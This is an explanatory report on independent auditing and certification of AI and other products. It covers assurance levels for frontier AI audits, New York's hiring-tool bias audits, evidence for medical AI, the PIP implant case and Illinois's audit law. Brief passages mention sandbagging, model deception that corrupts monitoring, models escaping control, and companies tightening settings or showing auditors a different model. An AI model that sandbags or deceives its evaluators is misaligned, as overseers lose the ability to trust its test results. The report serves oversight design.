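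At a minimum, an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but the auditor will still want the next contract. An AI auditor will also want continued access, since a company can refuse to show its next model to an auditor who embarrassed it over the last one. Paying auditors centrally would not remove that pressure unless the company also lost the power to choose which auditors get access.

Until then, Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards that other professions already use. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, and people who move between that company and the audit firm should observe a cooling-off period. The audit firm should disclose its financial ties, keep consulting separate from auditing, and avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Illinois and California have enacted independence rules for AI auditors.

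Dependence on one client is hard to avoid in a small market. In other fields, a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. An audit firm that earned all its income in equal shares from AI developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Few developers work at the frontier, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or audit firms that also do other work.

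### Why audit the company as well as its products

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on deep, secure access to non-public information. A system counts as *frontier* if it is general-purpose and its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

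Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the company's risks. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four forms of it:

- **The wrong model:** the auditors test the public chatbot, while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
- **The wrong settings:** the model stays the same, but the company later relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.
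- **Safe parts, unsafe whole:** the model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but helps with them when software splits the task into many small steps.
- **The wrong door:** the public service is well protected, but a thief could copy the model from the servers used for training and run it without any safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how the company uses it, and its governance, meaning who decides what and whether they follow their own rules. They check the hardware because a company that can't account for its computing power may have trained a system it hasn't shown them.

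Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a frontier audit would also test the models, so a company with excellent procedures but a dangerous product should fail it. When a company builds a product such as a CV tool on someone else's general-purpose model, an audit of that company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model's developer.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access and methods of the one below it.

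| Level | Time and scope | Access | Could reveal | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, on one system | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; selected documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
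| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least, on one or more systems and wider company practices | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs and data; decision records; staff from several departments | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; a choice of only the favourable test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, on all the company's activities | Everything inside all models; the training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
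| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, on the whole company and its hardware | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; full access for several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Accountants word limited assurance in the same negative form. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

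At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare release decisions with the company's rules. They could conclude, for instance, that the company followed its safety rule before a particular release. They still assume that what they sampled is typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

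AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The lead auditor stays for years, watches major decisions as they happen and accounts for the company's computing power. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who assumes the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and one use they foresee is checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

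They recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading, for example, if within the past year it had produced a system less than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable. Its first examples, in their view, included a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage its work. The review was by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

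The scale is useful because it requires auditors to state what they accepted without checking. But it grades access and effort, and nobody has measured how many unsound companies would pass at each level. "High assurance" is therefore a design goal rather than a measured result like the error rates Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to fool the verification tools, and those tests could begin to provide such measurements.

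Their treatment of payment is less convincing. They require the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, so the company can still hire its own auditor at both of the levels they recommend now. The Gujarat auditors took simple measurements that needed no special access, and most of their errors disappeared when their incentives changed. Changing who pays could therefore improve an AAL-1 audit too, and there is no technical reason to delay that change until AAL-3.

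### What the assessor may see

An assessor needs different access for different questions. These are some examples for the X-ray software and the CV tool:

- **Inputs and outputs only:** the assessor can count errors on its own test cases, but may be unable to tell why they occur.
- **Training data:** it can look for test patients who also appear in the training data, and for groups who hardly appear there at all.
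- **Versions without safeguards:** it can find out how bad the results would be if a filter failed.
- **The model's internals:** it can retrain or alter the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. It can also look for signs of *sandbagging*, where a model performs worse in a test than it is able to.
- **Records and staff:** it can learn whether anyone overruled a failed test before the release.

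Brundage and colleagues say that most outside evaluators of frontier AI have only the first kind of access. They want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is stricter than the rule for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, who can proceed without the source code if they think they can still do the audit.

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, even without intending to. Businesses considering a merger face the same problem. They use "clean teams", whose members see the confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give one side an advantage. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and split the most sensitive material among several people.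 Because these methods are well established, the need for secrecy justifies controlling auditors' access but is a weak reason to refuse it.

The security objection is stronger. Anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, might steal them or help someone else do so. Technology could let auditors run tests without being able to copy anything. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on specially protected chips, in a setup that also kept the auditor's questions secret from Anthropic. But the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use, and the method is still too inefficient for frontier models. For now, giving auditors full access to a leading model's weights requires vetting a few people and trusting them.

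The assessor's tests also have to stay secret, because they lose their value once they leak into training data. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission.

### Time, and the right to publish

Developers can now influence the timing and scope of an outside assessment. An assessor that gets a model two weeks before launch can run the tests it has already prepared, but has little time to follow up a strange result. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be free to widen an audit when something unexpected appears, and to choose their own measures and pass marks. If the company chooses the measures and pass marks, the auditor may only confirm that the company passed a test it designed itself.

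Advance notice gives the company being audited time to prepare. In Gujarat, plants knew the audit dates and could run their filters properly on those days. A company could similarly tighten an AI system's settings for the length of an audit. Checking at random times whether the system customers are using matches the audited one would catch this.

Most evaluators work under confidential contracts, which often limit what they may publish. Some companies have not even named the evaluators they used. Readers of a favourable report then can't tell whether the company also received unfavourable ones. This makes the report weaker evidence, just as a certificate is weaker evidence if the company got it after several undisclosed attempts.

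Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. METR has already done part of this for Anthropic's sabotage report, when it read an unredacted version and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers disclosure of who the evaluator was, what access it lacked and what it was not allowed to publish. A buyer can ask for those facts about any assessment, including one of a modest CV tool.

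### The people who do the work

Assessing AI is not yet a settled profession. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write technical standards, or train and certify others, in a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The interviewees broadly agreed that their job is to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, but disagreed about which activities this includes. Those with a background in finance thought "audit" should keep its strict regulatory meaning, while others used the word loosely because clients understood it.

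The interviewees said assessors need three kinds of knowledge: technical skill, especially in data science and statistics; law and policy, including how to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification; and risk management. Few people are expert in all three, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists. Some assessments need further expertise. A team testing a system that allocates housing, for example, may need a sociologist who knows how discrimination works in housing markets.

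Practitioners were divided on standards. Standards give assessors a common scope and make their work more consistent, but some practitioners found that they also narrow an assessment and its results. An auditor working from a checklist may not look for problems that aren't on it. Groves and colleagues recommend combining general standards with ones for particular sectors and types of system.

The interviewees also supported certifying professionals and accrediting their organisations, but disagreed about who should do it and doubted that it would solve everything. Groves and colleagues suggest dividing certification into modules, so that someone who audits credit scoring need not also qualify to audit social media. They expect regulation and market demand to drive the field towards professional status, but note that governments have recently been less keen to regulate.

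Fifteen interviews can show that practitioners disagree, but not how common each view is, and people who sell assessments gain from a recognised profession. Groves and colleagues also write that professionalising the industry "will build trust". Gujarat is a reason for caution, because qualifications can show that an auditor is able to find a fault, but not that the auditor will report it. Auditors there had the right degrees and official certification, and they still reported false numbers until somebody changed how they were chosen, paid and checked.

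The British government is trying to build such a profession without a general AI law behind it. Its September 2025 plan sets out three possible ways to assure the quality of independent assessors, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an article from an accountants' institute. BCS, a professional body for computing that supports the plan, says the plan includes a code of ethics and a consortium to shape registration and certification. Progress has been gradual. A year later, a new fund for AI assurance was opening for applications, but its priorities were still an open question in techUK's *One year on*, an event page from a trade association.

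### How accreditation could work

Accreditation covers only specific activities, so AI assessors would need separate accreditation for different fields, from medical images to biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for individual auditors, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional qualifications for specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. An audit organisation would earn accreditation by employing enough qualified people and showing that it controls the quality of its own work. People without the qualification could still do limited technical tasks under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit.

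The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body for AI modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw accreditation. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, the closest equivalent to a Gujarat re-check. Several governments would appoint its board members, many of them from outside both the AI and audit industries, to make it harder for one interest to capture the body.

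For accreditors, repeating an auditor's audits matters more than inspecting its paperwork. By reading an auditor's procedures, an accreditor can confirm only that they exist. Accreditors have missed bad certifiers in other industries, and they will miss them in AI if they never compare an auditor's findings with an independent measurement.

### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford this, but a start-up may not, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might give up a product because of the cost. They hope automation will lower the price, and they would reserve deeper audits for companies whose systems could do more harm. A levy proportional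 to revenue would also ease the burden on small firms, and it would mean that auditors aren't paid directly by the companies they audit.

The shortage of people is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce for evaluating frontier AI is only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. For the wider AI assurance market, Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 companies in Britain that offer goods or services, but only about 80 of them specialise in assurance. Many of the best-qualified experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding them all would shrink the pool further, so Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit but let them do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings.

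Universities could supply many more people, and large accounting or security firms could work with small specialist groups. Some auditors may avoid this work because they fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price falls after an honest report. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, while making sure that victims still have someone to sue.

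The shortage of auditors is a good argument for introducing compulsory audits gradually. If a law required AAL-2 audits of every developer next month, developers would hire whoever could produce a report quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn of this kind of corner-cutting. The shortage is a weaker argument against changing who pays, because when Duflo and colleagues offered auditors a fair flat fee from a central pool, more volunteered in both years than they could use.

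## How well certificates and compulsory audits have worked

AI certification is too new to have much of a record. The first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are less than three years old, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Better evidence comes from New York City, which has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and from medical AI, which regulators have been approving for years. Schemes outside AI have run longer and include a notorious failure and a clear success.

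### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

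The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor finds each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who advance, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the group's *impact ratio*. For the CV-screening tool that shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.70. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

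Ratios for combinations of sex and race can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader groups. In one of the rule's worked examples, the women's ratio is 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. That group had only 17 applicants, of whom seven got through, and an eighth would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unstable figures but may leave the smallest groups without one.

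US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer whose CV tool had a ratio of 0.70 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The employer might still lose a discrimination case under federal law.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the tool shows the recruiter only the top 20, and those are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio among the people the recruiter sees is 0.33.

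### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that this search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether that describes its hiring, and 23 of the 26 employers that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad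 result. Outsiders can't tell which of these employers should have complied, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published results look too good to be representative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, auditors of hiring tools told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the student search began. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because the city can fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published low ratio could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

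Selective publication can make a set of honest audits misleading. Suppose half of all tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish every good result but only one in five bad results. Then 83% of the published audits would show a ratio of at least 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because one report can contain dozens of ratios. If each ratio independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have a 51% chance of containing at least one.

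A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women get through, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, and another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the ratio would be 0.69 if none of them got through and 1.15 if all of them did. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

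Some audits were weak for other reasons. The rule allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor filled in the candidates' scores with a random number generator. Employers that share a tool may also pool their data, so a reader often can't tell how many of the applicants in an audit applied to the employer that posted it. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", sometimes when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

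### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, although rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook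 or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available.

Some of the 17 potential issues might turn out not to be violations, but the gap between one and 17 is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which DLA Piper says include written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

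The law has had some good effects. The public can now read more than a hundred audits, most of which would probably not exist without it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs. But nobody knows whether discrimination has fallen, because employers choose which tools to audit and which results to show. They also don't have to measure bias in the human decisions that a tool replaces. A good audit on an employer's website therefore gives job applicants little reassurance.

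### Approved radiology software and its published evidence

Most diagnostic software needs a notified body's approval before it can carry a CE mark in Europe, so medical AI has had far more outside scrutiny than hiring tools. Hospitals still can't see most of the evidence behind the mark. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products.

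In the latest update, a second *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) counted 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found that 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% in the original count. Among the 85 products that appeared in both counts, the share rose from 39% to 81%. Much of the early gap therefore arose because vendors sold products before papers about them were published.

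Most of the studies measured how accurately the software read images on its own. About a quarter examined its effects, for example whether radiologists made better diagnoses with it, whether patients' treatment changed, or whether it saved money. That proportion did not grow between the two counts, but the total number of papers did, so the share of products with at least one study of their effects rose from 18% to 31%. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor.

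A product without a published study may still work well. EU law requires makers of medical devices to supply clinical evidence before certification, but Antonissen and colleagues point out that this evidence is not public. The notified body may have seen a good study that the hospital can't read. A published paper also doesn't prove that a product works, since the counts record what kind of study exists, not how well the product performed. A hospital that finds no papers on its X-ray software should ask the vendor for the clinical evaluation it gave to the notified body, because even a refusal would be more informative than the lack of papers.

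Some specialities still have gaps in the evidence. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that a study of 16 CE-marked products for lung cancer screening found no peer-reviewed evidence for six. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* reviews 21 products and finds that vendors supplied most of the evidence to obtain certification. Seven products had independent publications, and none had evidence of better patient outcomes.

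Breast screening shows that better evidence is possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. This result gives a hospital better grounds for relying on the software than a CE mark does, because the trial measured what happened to patients when radiologists used it.

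### Recalls of medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all medical AI through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective test on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* finds that makers reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices and explicitly stated that there was none for a quarter. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

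Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Some devices had many recalls, however, and only 3.4% of the devices had one in their first year.

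Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical speciality. Companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

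The link with validation looks weaker in a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which followed 903 devices. Most of them are almost certainly in the earlier sample too.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

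In these raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to have a recall. But recalls were also far more common among devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than among software alone (2.1%). Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and many other characteristics in a model. For a typical combined device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

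Clinical testing before sale probably prevents some recalls, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of bad devices, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault and the company to act. A device that nobody monitors will have no recalls. The low overall recall rate is mildly reassuring about safety but provides almost no evidence of benefit. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, only three of the devices the FDA has cleared have been tested for whether they improve patient outcomes.

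### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that thousands of women received. It needed a notified body to approve its quality system and product design, and chose the German assessor TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the assessor, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. EU law already allowed it to arrive unannounced, carry out tests and demand any information it needed.

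Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV Rheinland that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court said regular, announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

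The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to act with "all due diligence" and stay alert. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take every step needed to find out whether the certificate could stand. According to the press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the end users of devices. Whether a patient can claim damages from a careless notified body depends on national law.

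The duty to be alert begins only when there is evidence of a problem, and in this case the evidence was in invoices and implants that the assessor had no duty to look at. A manufacturer that kept its paperwork tidy and prepared for each visit could avoid giving the assessor any reason for suspicion for years.

TÜV Rheinland assessed whether PIP had a system for making implants from the approved material, and PIP could have such a system on paper while using a different material. The same could happen with AI if a vendor showed its auditors test records for one model while its customers used a cheaper one.

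EU lawmakers have since closed part of the gap. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices. The EU AI Act has no equivalent rule on unannounced visits.

### Do management standards improve results?

PIP is one case, and a scheme that failed once may still do good on average. To measure the average effect, researchers have compared companies certified to ISO 9001 (quality management) or ISO 14001 (environmental management) with uncertified companies. But companies choose whether to seek a certificate. If well-run companies are more likely to seek one, certified companies will do better even if certification has no effect.

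Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far more likely to survive. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. If an ambitious new manager brought in ISO 9001 and also won more customers, the manager's effect might look like an effect of the standard.

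The evidence on ISO 14001 is also favourable. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, analysed more than 3,000 American facilities legally classed as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after adjusting for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to seek certification.

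These results suggest that management certification can accompany real improvement and is not only paperwork. Buyers of AI should still be careful about applying them to ISO/IEC 42001, because neither study measured whether certified companies' products were safe. Plants also measure their emissions, and regulators already limit them, whereas a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have no outside limit on its software's errors.

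### Inspections that made workplaces safer

The clearest success comes from inspection, another form of conformity assessment. California's workplace safety regulator inspects randomly chosen workplaces in hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business.

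Because the regulator chose which companies to inspect at random, self-selection cannot explain the difference. Two of the same researchers also studied ISO 9001 in the same state and found no fall in the total cost of injuries at companies that adopted it. The two results are not directly comparable, because ISO 9001 is about quality, while safety inspectors look for dangers to workers. But the contrast suggests that assessors reduce a particular harm more reliably when they look for it.

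### Which features went with success

| Feature | Where it went with better results | Where its absence went with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the assessed company decides who is assessed | California's inspections | New York employers decide whether the law covers their tools |
| The assessor examines the thing that could do harm | California's inspections; more tentatively, clinical studies of medical AI | TÜV Rheinland did not have PIP's implants inspected |
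| The company cannot prepare for the check | Unannounced re-checks of pollution readings in Gujarat | PIP knew about all eight visits |
| Somebody checks the assessors' work | The same re-checks in Gujarat | New York's department found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 |
| A bad result has consequences, and hiding it does not pay | Gujarat's regulator punished the worst polluters | In New York, publishing a bad ratio may cost more than hiding it |

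The only experimental evidence comes from Gujarat and California, and neither case isolates the effect of a single feature. The failures are even harder to interpret. For example, TÜV Rheinland might have missed the industrial silicone even on a surprise visit if it had looked only at the quality manual.

Good and bad assessments differ less in the assessors' formal independence than one might expect. New York's rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, and EU law set standards of independence for TÜV Rheinland. But in both schemes, the assessed company could choose the assessor and influence what the assessor saw.

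By these criteria, the EU AI Act's internal control procedure for CV-screening tools looks weak, since the provider controls every step before sale. National authorities could make up for some of this by copying California. Each year they could draw a random sample of these tools from the EU database, test each one on CVs that the providers have never seen, and compare the results with the accuracy stated in the instructions for use.

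## Laws that require AI audits or approve auditors

New York City let employers decide whether its audit law applied to them, and few published an audit. In 2026, Illinois and California passed AI audit laws. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. California will register auditors and give a special status to those with proven expertise, but its two laws don't require any company to use these auditors.

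### Whom the Illinois Act covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report incidents (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and Illinois added a yearly audit. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

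The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with such a model but revenue of $400 million needs no audit, though it must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The vendors of the X-ray software and the CV tool fall outside the Act unless they train models of that size themselves. Because the first threshold is based on computation rather than ability, a developer that trained an equally capable model with much less computation could also fall outside the Act.

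The Act's safety rules concern only *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. An Illinois audit will therefore not cover whether a hospital's AI system misses collapsed lungs or whether a hiring system is biased.

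### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and the risks from models that its own staff use.

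The yearly audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty. Section 10 also requires developers to publish a report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside Section 10, so an auditor could issue a clean report without checking whether the developer had told the state about a serious incident.

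The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, but skips the test for one release in ten. One auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not, especially if the untested model was the most capable. If either auditor considered the skipped test a "material deviation", they would have to describe it, explain it and give the developer's reasons. It therefore makes sense to read the list of deviations before the overall verdict.

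The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. It must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The Act doesn't set an AI Assurance Level or any other minimum depth for the audit. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

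### Independence, access and publication

Illinois doesn't license or approve auditors. The developer chooses one with "demonstrated competence", which must include experience employing or contracting with frontier model safety experts. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that wants to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. The Act has no rule on rotating auditors and no cooling-off period for people who move between the developer and the auditor.

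The access rule is broad. Auditors get all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions resemble the clean-team arrangements that companies use before a merger, and they are a fair condition of access. But the rule covers "materials" and doesn't mention running tests on the models or interviewing staff. An auditor that wants to do either would be wise to have that right written into the contract.

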